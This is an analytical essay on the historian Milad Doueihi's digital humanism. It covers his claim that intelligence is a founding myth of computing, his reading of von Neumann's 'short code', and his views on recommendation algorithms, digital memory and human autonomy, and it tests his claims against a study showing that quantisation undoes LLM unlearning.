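# Milad Doueihi on machine intelligence, algorithms and human autonomy

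## Who is Milad Doueihi, and what does he mean by digital humanism?

Milad Doueihi, born in Lebanon in 1959, is an American historian of religions who became one of the main French-language theorists of digital culture. He gave the expression *humanisme numérique* ("digital humanism") its French meaning, the study of the digital as a culture that changes people's idea of what a human being is. His views on machine intelligence and algorithms start from that idea.

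According to *Milad Doueihi*, a profile from the Belgian university UCLouvain, Doueihi specialises in the religions of the modern West, holds a degree from Cornell, and has taught at Johns Hopkins and in Canada and the United Kingdom. He founded a chair at Université Laval in Quebec. UCLouvain describes it as a chair of digital humanism, while La Vie des idées (2014), a French online review that interviewed him alongside the computer scientist and philosopher Jean-Gabriel Ganascia, describes it as a research chair on digital cultures. He later took the Humanum chair of digital humanism at Paris-Sorbonne. He also held a chair on the human being and the digital at the Collège des Bernardins, a Catholic centre for research and debate in Paris. *L'Humain face au défi du Numérique* (Valorso-Grandin, 2015), a summary of one of the chair's seminars, dates the chair to 2015–2017.

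Doueihi's current position is unconfirmed. The latest datable evidence is a notice in UP' Magazine that still describes him as co-holder of the Bernardins chair. It announces two public conversations at the Bernardins with the theologian Gemma Serrano, and the weekdays and dates fit March 2020. The Bernardins department named "Humanisme numérique" is still active. Institut Catholique de Paris' *L'humanité en milieu numérique* (2026), which announces a colloquium on 10 December 2026, lists one of the department's associate researchers.

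Four of his books are relevant here. *La grande conversion numérique* (2008) appeared in English as *Digital Cultures* in 2011. *Pour un humanisme numérique* (2011) is the main statement of his position, and *Qu'est-ce que le numérique ?* followed in 2013. *Du matérialisme numérique* (Doueihi and Louzeau, 2017), a 60-page volume, opened the Bernardins chair's series.

The English phrase "digital humanism" predates Doueihi's use of it, so *Milad Doueihi*, a profile from the Rotterdam art institution Kunstinstituut Melly, is too generous in crediting him with forging the term. *Introduction* (Lingua and colleagues, 2024), the editorial to a journal issue on digital humanism, traces the phrase to the title of a 1995 essay by Arthur Kroker on the media theorist Marshall McLuhan. Doueihi knew the essay and praised it in a footnote in 2011. He dates his own first sketch of the idea to a seminar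 in Oxford in April 2009.

### From computing to the digital

French has two words where English often uses one: *informatique*, the science and technique of programmed machines, and *le numérique*, "the digital", a loose label for anything electronic. Doueihi defines the digital more narrowly, as the social and cultural dimension of computing, in *La voix, la peau sont devenues des interfaces numériques* (2016), an interview with the Université de Genève's newspaper. He adds that computing comes out of mathematics.

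In *Pour un humanisme numérique*, Doueihi gives a longer, historical account. In the era of computing, he writes, people performed a fairly narrow range of operations, rooted in calculation, on machines that were hard to access. They worked sitting down, and the early vocabulary of the "page" and the "mouse" belonged to the desk. Then access became easy and constant. Phones, touchscreens, voice search and geolocation took the machine out of the office and made the body part of the interface. A cash machine used to be an interface to one service, a bank account, but by 2011, he thought, the everyday world had itself become the interface. As well as calculating, people were now making friends, building reputations, reading and commenting, and those practices produced categories and values that no engineer had specified.

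Computing remains part of Doueihi's account. He calls it the matrix of the digital, and says that the technical component needs constant watching because it serves economic interests. He claims that once a technique becomes a form of social action, it often escapes technical control, so describing the machinery will not explain what people do with it.

This is why he calls the digital a culture. He borrows an illustration from the anthropologist Marcel Mauss, who lay ill in a New York hospital, wondered where he had seen women walk the way his nurses did, and realized it was at the cinema. Back in Paris, Mauss noticed French girls walking the same way. Film had brought a way of walking across the Atlantic, though nobody had used it to teach people to walk. One patient's recollection is weak evidence about cinema and no evidence about the internet, but it illustrates the kind of effect Doueihi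 has in mind, a change in habits that one could not have predicted from the device's purpose.

Friendship is Doueihi's main digital example. Social networks took an old and demanding notion, simplified it, and made it the basic unit of the social ties they build. In *Une philosophie du numérique*, a long and sympathetic review of the book, Vitali Rosati (2011) stresses that Doueihi asks how the notion itself has changed rather than judging online friendship inferior to the classical kind.

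He also denies that the underlying code is neutral. Programming languages draw on English, and the choice of icons, the representation of texts and the categories that sort data all carry cultural assumptions. (A parenthesis in the same passage seems to exempt algorithms, as opposed to code, though the French is ambiguous.)

The warning against treating the digital as a "simple tool" is attributed differently in two versions of the same Geneva interview. In the published version, the phrase is part of the interviewer's question. In an earlier layout, Université de Genève's *Le numérique, plus qu'un outil, une nouvelle culture* (2016), Doueihi himself says the risk is that people go on thinking of the digital as a simple tool and miss the dimension that is "reshaping the human". Because the warning is about a "simple" tool, Doueihi doesn't need to deny that computers are tools, only that the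 description is sufficient. He could therefore accept a sceptic's point that cars and printing presses also changed habits and are still called tools.

### Why this is not digital humanities

Digital humanities is the use of digital tools in the humanities and social sciences, such as scanning archives, encoding texts and counting words across thousands of books. In the Université de Genève interview, Doueihi says he is inviting people to think more broadly and to place the digital within the long history of Western thought.

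A digital humanities project might track how often a word occurs across two centuries of texts in a digitised library. Doueihi would want to know how the library became searchable. He argues in the 2011 book that people confuse preservation with access, when the archive's structure, classifications and tags determine what a reader can find and even what counts as legible. He was scathing about the research topics Google funded on its scanned books, which he thought recycled received ideas about how literary and historical research works.

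Vitali Rosati presents a sharp disagreement between digital humanism and digital humanities. He argues that digital humanities subjects the digital to the existing categories of the humanities, which cannot work because the digital is changing those categories. Doueihi is milder. He calls his title "in some sense polemical", but he welcomes the shift in English from "humanities computing" to "digital humanities", which he reads as the same passage from computing to the digital. He expects the field to grow into digital humanism, and some of the field has tried to do so. A later French book, *Humanités numériques*, claims the heritage of digital humanism while arguing for early training in code and algorithms. The distinction is better understood as separating two sets of questions than two camps of researchers.

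Doueihi takes his method from Giambattista Vico, the eighteenth-century Neapolitan philosopher who opposed Descartes's ambition to bring all knowledge under mathematical order. Vico took from Aristotle the image of the lead ruler used by builders on Lesbos, which bent to follow the shape of a stone. On this view, scholars should adapt their method to the object they study. Doueihi therefore works as a philologist of the digital, tracing how words such as "friend", "document" and "archive" change in meaning as they move onto platforms.

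### Three humanisms and a fourth

Doueihi takes his history of humanism from the anthropologist Claude Lévi-Strauss, who distinguished three humanisms in a note written for UNESCO in August 1956. The aristocratic humanism of the Renaissance grew from the rediscovery of Greek and Latin texts. The bourgeois and "exotic" humanism of the nineteenth century grew from European contact with the civilisations of Asia. The democratic humanism of the twentieth century is that of the anthropologist, who treats every activity of every human society as worth studying, including oral myth.

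Doueihi is interested in how each discovery forced scholars to invent a method, and how that method then unsettled something. His Renaissance example is Lorenzo Valla, who closely read the Latin of the Donation of Constantine, a document the papacy used to support its claims to temporal power, and showed that it could not be authentic. His work weakened the Church's authority. Contact with Asia led to comparative linguistics, which prompted scholars to return to the Bible with new questions. Anthropology produced the structural method.

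Digital humanism is then a fourth humanism. In the Université de Genève interview, he says that all three earlier moments changed people's relation to the document, and that the digital modifies all three by introducing "new variables". In the 2011 book he is more specific. A printed text gets much of its authority from being fixed, whereas a digital file can change format while looking the same to its reader. Anthropologists had a field, a territory some distance from home. Online, belonging no longer depends on location, and identity is tied less closely to ancestry and land. The space people can inhabit first widened, as networks opened it to more of them, and then narrowed under the pressure to be immediate and visible.

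The parallel is weak in one respect. Renaissance scholars found manuscripts, and anthropologists found societies that Europeans had not studied, but the digital is something people built. Laurent Etre raised a version of this problem with Doueihi in the weekly *L'Humanité Dimanche*, asking what digital humanism's discovery was supposed to be (Etre (2016), in *L'humanisme numérique vise à repérer ce qui peut être conservé de l'humanisme*). The best answer is in the book, where Doueihi writes that the task is no longer to discover the other but "to discover oneself differently". That is a reasonable aim for a discipline, but it is far from what "discovery" meant for Valla.

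### Objections to the word "humanism"

Etre's interviewer also asked whether humanism implies a stable human essence, which would conflict with a technology that rewards change. The headline quotes Doueihi as saying that digital humanism aims to identify what can be kept of classical humanism. This addresses the objection only indirectly, but it suggests he expects some of classical humanism to go.

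Doueihi goes further in the 2011 book, where he describes the person online as a "digital cultural being", convertible and extensible, and suggests, following the programmer Tim Bray, that we might stop saying "users" and just say "humans". It is hard to find a fixed essence in that description, but he does rely on some fairly stable traits. He suggests that shaping space is part of what is proper to humans, and in Geneva he called forgetting a human characteristic. He seems to think that a few human capacities persist while the forms they take can change. This view is moderate and probably defensible, but he doesn't argue for it at length.

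Vitali Rosati objects from the opposite side. If the digital shapes what a human being is, and the method has to adapt to the digital, it is unclear from what position anyone could criticize it. He connects this worry to Heidegger's complaint that every humanism ends up with closed categories. Digital humanism might only describe what digital culture has already made of us, without offering any way to steer it. This seems to me the most damaging objection to the project, because it follows from Doueihi's own choice of a flexible ruler.

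Vitali Rosati finds a reply in the book's fourth chapter, on forgetting. Digital memory is meant to keep everything and cannot accommodate forgetting, so forgetting gives the critic a position outside the system. Doueihi illustrates this with the hero of Philip K. Dick's story *The Variable Man*, who enters a closed system as a factor that nobody could predict. The story shows what is missing but not how anyone would supply it. Doueihi's own practice offers a more ordinary answer. A historian who knows what friendship or an archive used to be already has something to compare the present with, and can adjust the standard without discarding it.

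Other criticism concerns whose humanity is at stake. Lingua and colleagues report that posthuman and feminist philosophers reject humanism as a Western and masculine worldview that passes for universal. Decolonial writers add that historical humanisms excluded and dehumanised whole populations. In their editorial, Lingua and colleagues concede that these criticisms "have hit the mark", but reply that they change humanism's boundaries without removing the reason for having a humanism, which is to respond to new forms of alienation. The editors are not neutral, because Lingua and Serrano have directed the Bernardins department that builds on Doueihi's work. Much of the criticism in their issue also targets the Vienna Manifesto, a 2019 statement of a separate, more policy-minded digital humanism.

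Some of this criticism applies to Doueihi anyway. Antonio Lucci and Andrea Osti, whose paper the editorial summarises, object that digital humanists take settled, urban life for granted and treat technology as a mere tool in the hands of an unchanging human. The objection about tools does not apply to Doueihi at all, but the one about urban life does, since he describes the digital world as a "virtual urbanism", even if the people he puts in it are on the move.

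Doueihi had anticipated the problem of Eurocentrism. He calls the digital a Western product but a global reality, and lists the document, the person, the archive, heritage and friendship as Western notions built into it. He cites the anthropologist Jack Goody's charge that the West appropriated humanism as part of colonising others. He also thinks the spread of these notions ends Western supremacy, because people elsewhere receive them on their own terms.

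His evidence for that last claim is concrete but thin, with no figures or cases. In the Université de Genève interview he says that interfaces and platforms are much the same everywhere, but that people in Korea, China, Japan, India and Brazil "inhabit" them differently, through choices that are partly individual and partly traditional. He says the differences are widest over what counts as private or confidential. If the tools are the same, though, these differences in use don't change the design or its categories. A 2017 study day at the Bernardins, which followed his work, also considered different tools. According to *Speaking on Digital Cultures at Collège des Bernardins in Paris*, a participant's account, the programme covered alternatives to Google and Facebook and the cultures they create, with speakers whose work dealt with Asia, the Middle East and India. Such alternatives are a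 better test of his claim than different habits on one platform. Doueihi had put off imagining a non-Western digital path until scholars understood how technology had absorbed the Western concepts, and his genealogy of humanisms stays inside what he calls "our Western tradition".

The most recent complaint is that "humanism" has become a slogan. In *Le Monde* in April 2024, Jean-François Lucas attacked appeals to humanism in French speeches on digital technology and AI and, most recently, in the report that the government's Artificial Intelligence Commission had given President Macron that March. As Renaissance Numérique's *Artificial intelligence* (2024) summarises the article, people take "humanism" to mean benevolence and concern for the common good, while many in the digital sector use it more narrowly to mean the individual, free choice and personal responsibility. Lucas wants anyone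 who claims to care about "humans" to accept a responsibility that extends beyond the individual and the nation. He also wants designers of AI systems to pay more attention to the social, cognitive, ethical and environmental consequences of their technical choices.

The summary does not mention Doueihi, and the charge largely does not apply to his usage. He proposed a field of study, and a person can study how platforms change friendship without promising that any product will be humane. But he chose a word with a warm everyday sense, and others used it differently. Lingua and colleagues note that by 2015, four years after his book, the consultancy Gartner was using "digital humanism" for a business ethic of putting people before technology.

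## Why does he call intelligence a founding myth of computing?

Doueihi's fullest statement on machine intelligence takes up only a few paragraphs of *De l'intelligence artificielle aux humanités numériques*, a 2014 interview that he and Ganascia gave to Stephan-Eloise Gras. Gras asked how Doueihi's AI research related to his claim in a 2011 book that digital culture constantly calls on myths. He replied that one has to start from intelligence, which differs profoundly from artificial intelligence, although the variety of AI schools has partly hidden the difference. He called intelligence, "and not artificial intelligence", one of the founding myths of computing, which he distinguished from the digital.

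Doueihi doesn't define "myth" in the interview, but as a historian of religions he is unlikely to mean just a falsehood. In 2011 he compared the founding myths of digital culture to ancient creation stories. His examples were mostly ambitions, such as making everything accessible and converting the whole human heritage. He probably uses "founding myth" to mean an idea of what a technology is for that its makers take for granted while they build it.

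Doueihi planned to reread the early texts of the authors he calls the "four musketeers": Alan Turing, John von Neumann, Claude Shannon (who founded information theory) and Norbert Wiener (who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines). He says that in each of them, a notion of intelligence carries assumptions that allowed engineers to build the first computing machine. These assumptions also shaped how the science developed and how people received it.

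According to the interview's introduction, he was preparing a book on the concept of intelligence, which would presumably have included these readings. It doesn't seem to have appeared. The biographical notes on him in IdRef, the authority file of French university libraries, go up to 2023 and don't mention it, and his short 2017 volume with Louzeau is about digital materialism. The philosopher Catherine Malabou did publish a French book on how the concept of intelligence developed, which Fournier (2018) reviewed in *Intelligence, Still Artificial*. Doueihi's own thesis is only sketched, and the evidence for it has to come from other sources.

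### Which way does the influence run?

Doueihi's wording suggests that ideas of intelligence came first and the machine followed. He doesn't argue here that computation redefined intelligence, though that claim would suit digital humanism and his mention of reception leaves room for it.

The chronology supports his view. Marx writes in *Is a history of intelligence possible?* that the concept of intelligence became more prominent in European thought during the nineteenth century, competing with concepts such as mind and understanding. The pioneers of computing could therefore borrow an existing concept.

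Turing's 1936 paper on computable numbers is a harder case. *Actualité de Turing* (Longo and Lassègue, 2020) explains that the "computer" in that paper is a person with squared paper. His behaviour at any moment depends on the symbols he sees and his "state of mind", and he doesn't need to understand the symbols. Longo and Lassègue describe this as a man making himself a machine. The abstract machine is therefore modelled on human mental work, but only on the part that needs no intelligence. Turing discussed whether machines could think in a 1950 paper, when the first computers were already running.

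The evidence is more direct for von Neumann. In her preface to von Neumann (1958), *The Computer & the Brain*, his widow Klara recalls that he and his colleagues tried to imitate some known operations of the living brain when they designed their computer at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. But she also says he had turned to fast computing machines because his wartime work on shock waves needed enormous calculations.

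Wiener imagined a mind too, though it belonged to an enemy. Najafi and Galison (2003), in *The Ontology of the Enemy*, recount that he volunteered for American war research in September 1940 and then spent several years on an anti-aircraft predictor, a device for calculating where a plane would be moments later so that gunners could aim there. Its success depended partly on what kind of enemy he imagined at the controls. This history supports Doueihi's thesis, but it contradicts his remark later in the interview that Wiener "always refused" to take part in war projects. Doueihi was probably thinking of Wiener's refusal to do military work after the war, since he is contrasting Wiener with von Neumann.

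Shannon is the weakest of the four cases. He applied propositional logic to switching circuits, which counts as an assumption about intelligence only if one already equates thinking with logic.

The claim that intelligence was one of computing's founding ideas holds up reasonably well. The claim that it made the first machines possible is too strong, because ballistics, hydrodynamics and a problem in mathematical logic would have given people reasons to design them anyway. Doueihi's argument may be stronger as an account of how people received the machines. An article in La Vie des idées (2025) argues that expressions such as "machine learning" implicitly credit devices with capacities traditionally reserved for persons, and that transhumanists have spread such metaphors widely.

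### What a short code is

Doueihi's most interesting argument relies on the end of the book that von Neumann wrote as lectures while dying of cancer and never finished. Von Neumann uses "code" to mean a system of instructions that makes an automaton perform an organised task. A complete code gives the machine's own orders, fully specified, and a short code makes one machine imitate another.

Suppose machine A can add, count down by one and check whether a counter has reached zero, while machine B can multiply. "Multiply 3 by 4" is a valid order on B and nonsense on A. A programmer can solve this by giving A a short code, which works as follows:

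1. A examines the incoming order and checks whether it has the form of one of B's orders.
2. If it does, A sets a total to 0 and a counter to 4.
3. A adds 3 to the total, lowers the counter by one, and repeats until the counter reaches 0.

The total goes 3, 6, 9, 12, and A returns 12. A person who sends orders and reads answers could believe they were using B, and could not tell from the answer whether A had added four 3s or three 4s. But the programmer had to know B's orders in advance to write code that recognised them.

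Von Neumann credits Turing with showing that one machine can imitate any other in this way. The codes are called "short" because programmers wanted to write more briefly than a machine's own orders allowed. The philosophers Paul and Patricia Churchland note in a foreword to the book that people now call these codes high-level programming languages.

### Mathematics as a secondary language

Von Neumann then compares the computer with the nervous system. Small early errors grow in a long calculation, so a computer handling problems as complicated as the brain's would need to be precise to ten or twelve decimal places. Nerves signal the intensity of a stimulus by the frequency of their pulses, usually between 50 and 200 a second, which is precise to two or three decimal places at most. But this signal is reliable, because losing a few pulses hardly changes the frequency.

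A system this imprecise can't rely on long chains of steps. Von Neumann's example is the retina, which reorganises the visual image in three successive synapses. He concludes that logic and mathematics in the nervous system must differ in structure from the written kind, which may be a historical accident, as Greek and Sanskrit are. When people talk mathematics, he suggests, they may be using "a secondary language" built on the one the nervous system uses, much as a short code is built on a machine's own instructions.

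The brain corresponds to machine A, and mathematics to the set of orders for machine B. Someone who multiplies 3 by 4 on paper is using B's orders, while their neurons do something else.

Doueihi reports the doubt about universal mathematics correctly, and complains that most computer scientists have neglected it. But he then says that computing, as people invented it at the time, is "something like" a short code, which gives access to the same results as the brain but never to the brain's language. Von Neumann instead suggests that mathematics is the short code and that the brain is the machine running it. In Doueihi's version, the computer runs the short code and imitates the brain.

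This change causes a problem because a short code has to recognise the orders of the machine it imitates. A computer that imitated the brain by short code would therefore need the brain's language, which Doueihi says computing can never reach. A machine that produced the brain's outputs without that language would just be a different machine.

Doueihi can be read more charitably. He thinks computing comes out of mathematics, so if mathematics is only a secondary language, computers use a secondary language too. This seems a fair extension of the text, but it doesn't justify "never". Von Neumann says the outward form of our mathematics is a poor guide to the brain's language, but he then uses mathematics to infer several things about that language, including that it is statistical and works in few steps. He also hoped that studying the nervous system mathematically would change how people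 see mathematics.

### Would different methods count against machine intelligence?

If computers reach the brain's results by other means, whether this counts against their intelligence depends on what "intelligence" means. If it means an ability to solve problems, the difference in method doesn't matter, just as A's use of repeated addition doesn't make 12 a worse answer. The Churchlands take roughly this view. They stress that the brain's strategy is very different from a standard computer's, but they don't see this as a reason to give up on artificial intelligence, since engineers can also build parallel networks of artificial neurons. In another foreword, the futurist Ray Kurzweil credits von Neumann with defining the "essential equivalence" of brain and computer, which is hard to reconcile with the book's closing pages, which are mostly about how they differ.

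If intelligence also requires understanding, equal results don't settle whether a machine is intelligent. Ganascia cites the philosopher John Searle's Chinese room, a thought experiment meant to show that no program, however complex, amounts to a human mind. But Searle's objection would also apply to a program written in the brain's own code, so it doesn't specifically support an argument about different languages.

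Longo and Lassègue offer a better argument for a limit. They hold that computation is an interface that captures only what is formal and discrete in a phenomenon. The brain is partly continuous. For instance, nerve pulses trigger a chemical secretion, and receptors that sense it start new pulses. Kurzweil answers that digital machines can emulate continuous quantities to any desired precision. Longo and Lassègue could reply with Poincaré's discovery that equations can fully determine a process whose course nobody can predict, so even a very close approximation may diverge from the original. That would be a serious obstacle to copying one particular brain, but it seems less serious for intelligence in general, because the approximation could still behave as some other brain might.

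Doueihi's point is stronger against the narrower inference that a machine's success at a task explains how people do it. His point also matters for untested cases. A true short code reproduces B's behaviour on every order, but a machine that had only matched B on a thousand multiplications might get the next one wrong.

His remark also predates the current dominance of artificial neural networks, whose parallel layout is modeled on the brain's. Running one on an ordinary serial processor comes close to a short code in the strict sense, because one kind of machine imitates another. But the processor imitates a simplified model of neurons, and the Churchlands warn that such models show little of the subtlety of real neurons.

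### Is computing a "technique"?

The French word *technique* covers both technology and technical skill, and French philosophy has a long tradition of writing about it. Doueihi mentions Jacques Ellul on technical systems and the autonomy of machines, Gilbert Simondon on the mode of existence of technical objects, and Bruno Latour on the inseparability of technique and morality. He says all three remain within a metaphysical tradition. He then asks whether computing undermines the use of the word "technique" to describe what the digital is today. Near the end of the interview, he says outright that computing "is not a technique".

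This reverses Doueihi's view in 2011, when he called computing the truly technical dimension of the digital. He doesn't explain the change, and the interview contains no full argument for the new position. A reader can build one from the short code. A loom has a particular function, but a computer doesn't, because it can imitate any other machine whose behaviour someone can encode. If its designers also built assumptions about intelligence into it, calling it a means to an end leaves out a lot. This argument is an inference from his materials, and it works only against a narrow idea of technique. Latour had already denied that techniques are mere means, in the line Doueihi quotes.

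Doueihi also questions whether computing has one universal rationality or several. He credits the phrase "computational rationality" to the computer scientist Jeannette Wing, but he probably means "computational thinking", the term she is known for. His example of a clash between rationalities is Wikipedia, which he says applies a scientific model of objectivity to every subject and therefore requires consensus. He says consensus works remarkably well in physics but is usually not what scholars in the humanities are looking for. But Wikipedia's neutrality policy asks editors to report competing views, so the example is weaker than he suggests.

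### Ganascia's alternative

Ganascia's account begins in 1955, when the mathematician John McCarthy, with Shannon, Marvin Minsky and Nathaniel Rochester, applied for funding for a summer project on what they called "artificial intelligence". They applied to the Rockefeller Foundation, not the National Science Foundation as Ganascia says. According to Philanthropy Roundtable, the foundation awarded them $7,500.

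Ganascia says the aim was to study intelligence by artificial means, but the public soon mistook this for a plan to recreate it. The proposers thought they could split intelligence into aspects and have a machine reproduce each one separately, so they could begin without defining intelligence, which Ganascia considers the clever part. He finds their approach less ambitious than cybernetics, which looked for general laws and which Wiener hoped to turn into a kind of theory of government.

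*A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues, 1955) supports much of this. It does not define intelligence, and it lists seven topics, among them language, neuron nets, self-improvement and creativity. But McCarthy and his colleagues also want to make machines solve "kinds of problems now reserved for humans", so the public did not misunderstand them much. Ganascia is also inconsistent about Shannon. He names Shannon among the people behind the proposal, then says that Doueihi's four musketeers, who include Shannon, worked on intelligence and not on artificial intelligence.

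The proposal is also good evidence for Doueihi's claim, at least about AI. The project started from the conjecture that people can describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it, which is a large assumption about intelligence. The proposal's first topic also restates Turing's result that if a machine can do a job, someone can program a computer to simulate that machine.

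Doueihi and Ganascia disagree, though neither says so, about whether leaving "intelligence" undefined was a good idea. Ganascia is right that it let researchers get on with building things. Doueihi's worry applies later, when someone has to decide whether a machine that reproduces several aspects of intelligence is intelligent, and the founders' work gives no criterion.

### Why Turing and not Father Busa?

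Histories of the digital humanities usually begin with Roberto Busa, an Italian Jesuit who used IBM machines to index the works of Thomas Aquinas. Doueihi prefers to begin with Turing. He thinks scholars who follow Busa risk reducing computing to a set of tools, statistical or otherwise, whereas Turing combined a philosophical and a literary outlook in his idea of a machine that could learn and think. This choice follows from the founding-myth thesis, because if computing began with ideas about intelligence, it was never simply a tool that scholars later applied to texts.

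The literary side of this is plausible. Longo and Lassègue find that in all his papers Turing holds an imaginary dialogue with the reader and habitually puts himself in the place of whatever he describes. In the 1950 paper that introduced the imitation game, now known as the Turing test, he explores from the inside what it is to be a man, a woman or a machine.

Doueihi goes too far when he calls Turing the only person of that period in whom the literary and computing meet. Busa was processing Aquinas by machine in the same years, and Ganascia had just mentioned Vannevar Bush's Memex, a 1945 design for a hypertext device modelled on human memory. Clivaz and Le Deuff, in *Exprimer les humanités numériques en francophonie*, agree with Doueihi that the history can start with someone other than Busa. They add that Turing is best read alongside Ada Lovelace, whose notes on Charles Babbage's Analytical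 Engine date from 1843, and that the history should include women. The usual story about Busa is still the more convincing account of who taught whom, but Doueihi is choosing an intellectual ancestor for the field he would like the digital humanities to become.

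## What does he think algorithms do to memory and human autonomy?

Doueihi's clearest remark about algorithms comes from the same 2014 interview, where he told Gras that their development raises questions about the links between autonomy and automation. He called the autonomy "of a piece of software, of the algorithm, or of other cultural beings" a computational, political and ethical question. That remark is about the autonomy of machines. Human autonomy comes up in the Geneva interview two years later, but he doesn't explain in either interview how the two are related.

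### What is a cultural being?

The phrase comes from Yves Jeanneret, a French scholar of communication. Doueihi borrowed it in 2011 to describe digital objects. He said digital culture encourages people to credit these objects with their own dynamic, intelligence and even autonomy. He had in mind connected devices, which increasingly exchanged data without human intervention, and keywords, which software and users were attaching to everything. These keywords had come to control which information and relationships people could reach.

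Later in the same text he calls code a living form that evolves in its own way, and denies that it is an intelligence in search of a little humanity. This is hard to reconcile with the "intelligence" he had just granted digital objects. The most defensible reading is that a cultural being is something whose effects go beyond what its makers intended, because people keep using it, adapting to it and changing it, and that it need not want anything itself. Suppose a video site ranks films by how long people watch them. Film-makers respond with longer introductions, the company adjusts the formula, and after a few years the films share a recognisable style that no engineer designed.

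On this reading, a payroll program is fully automated but has little autonomy in Doueihi's sense, because it does much the same thing every month. He names the three kinds of question without explaining them, but one can infer that the question becomes political because someone owns the ranking formula, and ethical because someone should answer for its effects.

In the 2011 book, he discusses machine autonomy at some length through the film *Tron* (1982), in which a nearly autonomous Master Control Program treats loyalty to human users as heresy. Doueihi finds this picture of humans against machines simplistic, though influential, and notes that the humans win because they know how to program. He also says that automation carries great risks "in this perspective", a phrase that ties the warning to the film's view of technology and makes it weaker than it first sounds.

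### An identity with many voices

In the Université de Genève interview, Doueihi says the two most significant developments of the time are mass data collection and geolocation, which feeds the big platforms' recommendation engines. He says these developments produce a "polyphonic" identity. Recommendation engines shape this identity from profiles, traces and collected data, and it alters a person's traditional identity.

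"Polyphonic" means many-voiced, and only some of the voices are the person's own. A woman might describe herself as a cellist in her profile, while her phone's location shows that she spends her Saturdays at garden centres. A platform therefore offers her gardening videos. She watches a few, which leaves new traces, and the platform then recommends even more gardening videos. Doueihi doesn't describe this loop, but an engine could hardly shape an identity if it only recorded tastes.

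In his 2011 book, Doueihi describes a new kind of "neighbourhood", which can be mathematical, semantic or geographical. Things count as relevant to a person because they are close in one of these senses, and he thought the resulting economy of recommendation was only beginning. In *Digital Dark Age*, an interview on the website of a 2013 music festival, he says that Google is turning from a search engine into a recommendation engine, which troubles him because it changes what counts as relevant. He objects to people reading an intention into an archived trace. He also doubts the "absolutism" of the promises made for statistical models, and wants to look at how their makers built them. He sees a possible move from prediction to prescription, where a system that prescribes what someone watches can help make its own predictions come true.

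This explains his impatience with the phrase "simple tool". People usually pick up a tool for a purpose they already have. If a recommendation engine helps form that purpose, a description that starts with the user's aims leaves out the engine's influence on them.

But booksellers, friends and advertisers also shape people's tastes, and Doueihi offers no measurement of how much more the engines do. In Geneva he concludes only that understanding the change will help people negotiate, individually and collectively, how to keep "a certain form of autonomy" in the face of digitisation. He doesn't define that autonomy or say with whom people would be negotiating.

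### Can a machine forget and then remember?

Doueihi contrasts digital information with human memory, in which a person can forget an event for twenty years and then recall it all at once. He says that anything that exists in digital form can be found again, but that it cannot be recreated once it disappears.

In the festival interview, Doueihi says that digital technology allows for forgetting only as a technical failure, and that data disappears along with the companies that hold it. On his account, digital systems do lose things, but not in a way that can reverse itself. In archives, whatever happened to survive used to become heritage, but now someone must choose what to keep, and people are bad at guessing what will matter. His example is the French national library, which was struggling to decide where the French internet begins and ends.

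Vitali Rosati quotes the 2011 book's claim, made in connection with Nietzsche, that people must be able to forget in order to innovate and see things differently. If machines can't forget in this way, a culture that relies on them for its memory may find it harder to change.

Machine learning is a good test of the contrast because a trained model stores its knowledge in numerical weights rather than in separate records. A given fact usually has no single location among the weights. Developers who want to remove private or copyrighted material can try machine unlearning, in which they adjust the weights until the model stops producing the material, while trying to preserve its other abilities.

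In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) quantised language models that had undergone unlearning, which means they stored each weight less precisely, a routine way to make a model smaller. With unlearning methods designed to protect general usefulness, the full-precision models retained an average of 21% of the knowledge they were meant to lose. After quantisation to four bits per weight, they retained 83%.

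This happened because unlearning had moved the weights only slightly. Suppose it changes a weight from 0.82 to 0.79. Rounded to one decimal place, both numbers are 0.8, so the rounding undoes the unlearning.

So before quantisation, much of the knowledge was still in the model, but ordinary questions could not retrieve it. Doueihi thought this could not happen in digital systems. He could reply that the knowledge had never disappeared, so his rule still holds. But the memory that comes back to a person after twenty years must also have survived somewhere in the brain. If that memory counts as forgotten while it is dormant, the model's knowledge should too.

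The result therefore counts against his claim as he stated it, which was about the digital in general. A narrower claim about stored records is still defensible, but it needs qualifying. Since a European court ruling in May 2014, people in the EU can ask search engines to drop certain pages from the results for their names. A page that stays online but that hardly anyone finds is at least partly forgotten, though a later link can bring it back to attention.

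Human memory still differs in one way. A smell or a tune can revive a memory because it means something to the person, whereas the models recovered theirs through a rounding operation unrelated to the content. The study also didn't test whether forgetting helps anyone think, so it doesn't address Doueihi's point about creativity. For someone who wants their data removed, though, a model that only seems to have forgotten it is worse than either of the two states he described.

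### Withdraw or take part?

When someone in Geneva asked Doueihi whether anything could escape digitisation, he said he didn't know. He hoped some things would, including forgetting and strategies of disconnection, circumvention and retreat. He expected these strategies to become more important as digitisation spread.

That same week, *L'Humanité Dimanche* published an interview in which Etre asked Doueihi whether algorithms beyond people's control were making them predictable. The magazine highlighted his statement that, to resist uniformity and predictability, people must "invest" computation and not desert it. The French verb *investir* can mean both to move into a place and to put effort into something, so he is asking people to occupy computation.

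The two responses are compatible when they apply to different things. A programmer who leaves her phone at home on Sundays to avoid data collection can still help to design a search engine. Circumvention even depends on taking part, because someone has to understand a tracking system to get round it. Vitali Rosati similarly reads Dick's "variable man" as someone who gets inside the code to change it.

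They conflict more when many people choose retreat. If engines assess people by their neighbours, a person who disconnects may still face predictions based on those who stayed. The people who leave also stop influencing the data and the design. Retreat may protect part of one person's life, but it does little about uniformity, which was the subject of Etre's question and Doueihi's answer.

In 2011 Doueihi wrote that code, in principle, gives responsibility to informed users and competent individuals, because they can read and modify it. But few people have that competence, and many companies keep their code closed. With trained models, even a competent reader learns less from the code than Doueihi supposed, because much of the behaviour depends on the weights. The unlearning result illustrates this, since people who could inspect and modify every weight still failed to remove what they wanted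 to.

Doueihi says almost nothing about particular automated decisions. His examples are friendship, archives, search and recommendation, and he doesn't work through a case in which a system refuses someone a loan, a job or a benefit. His two responses, disconnecting from a system and rewriting it, don't fit such cases well. A Dutch parent whom the tax authority wrongly flagged for childcare benefit fraud could do neither.

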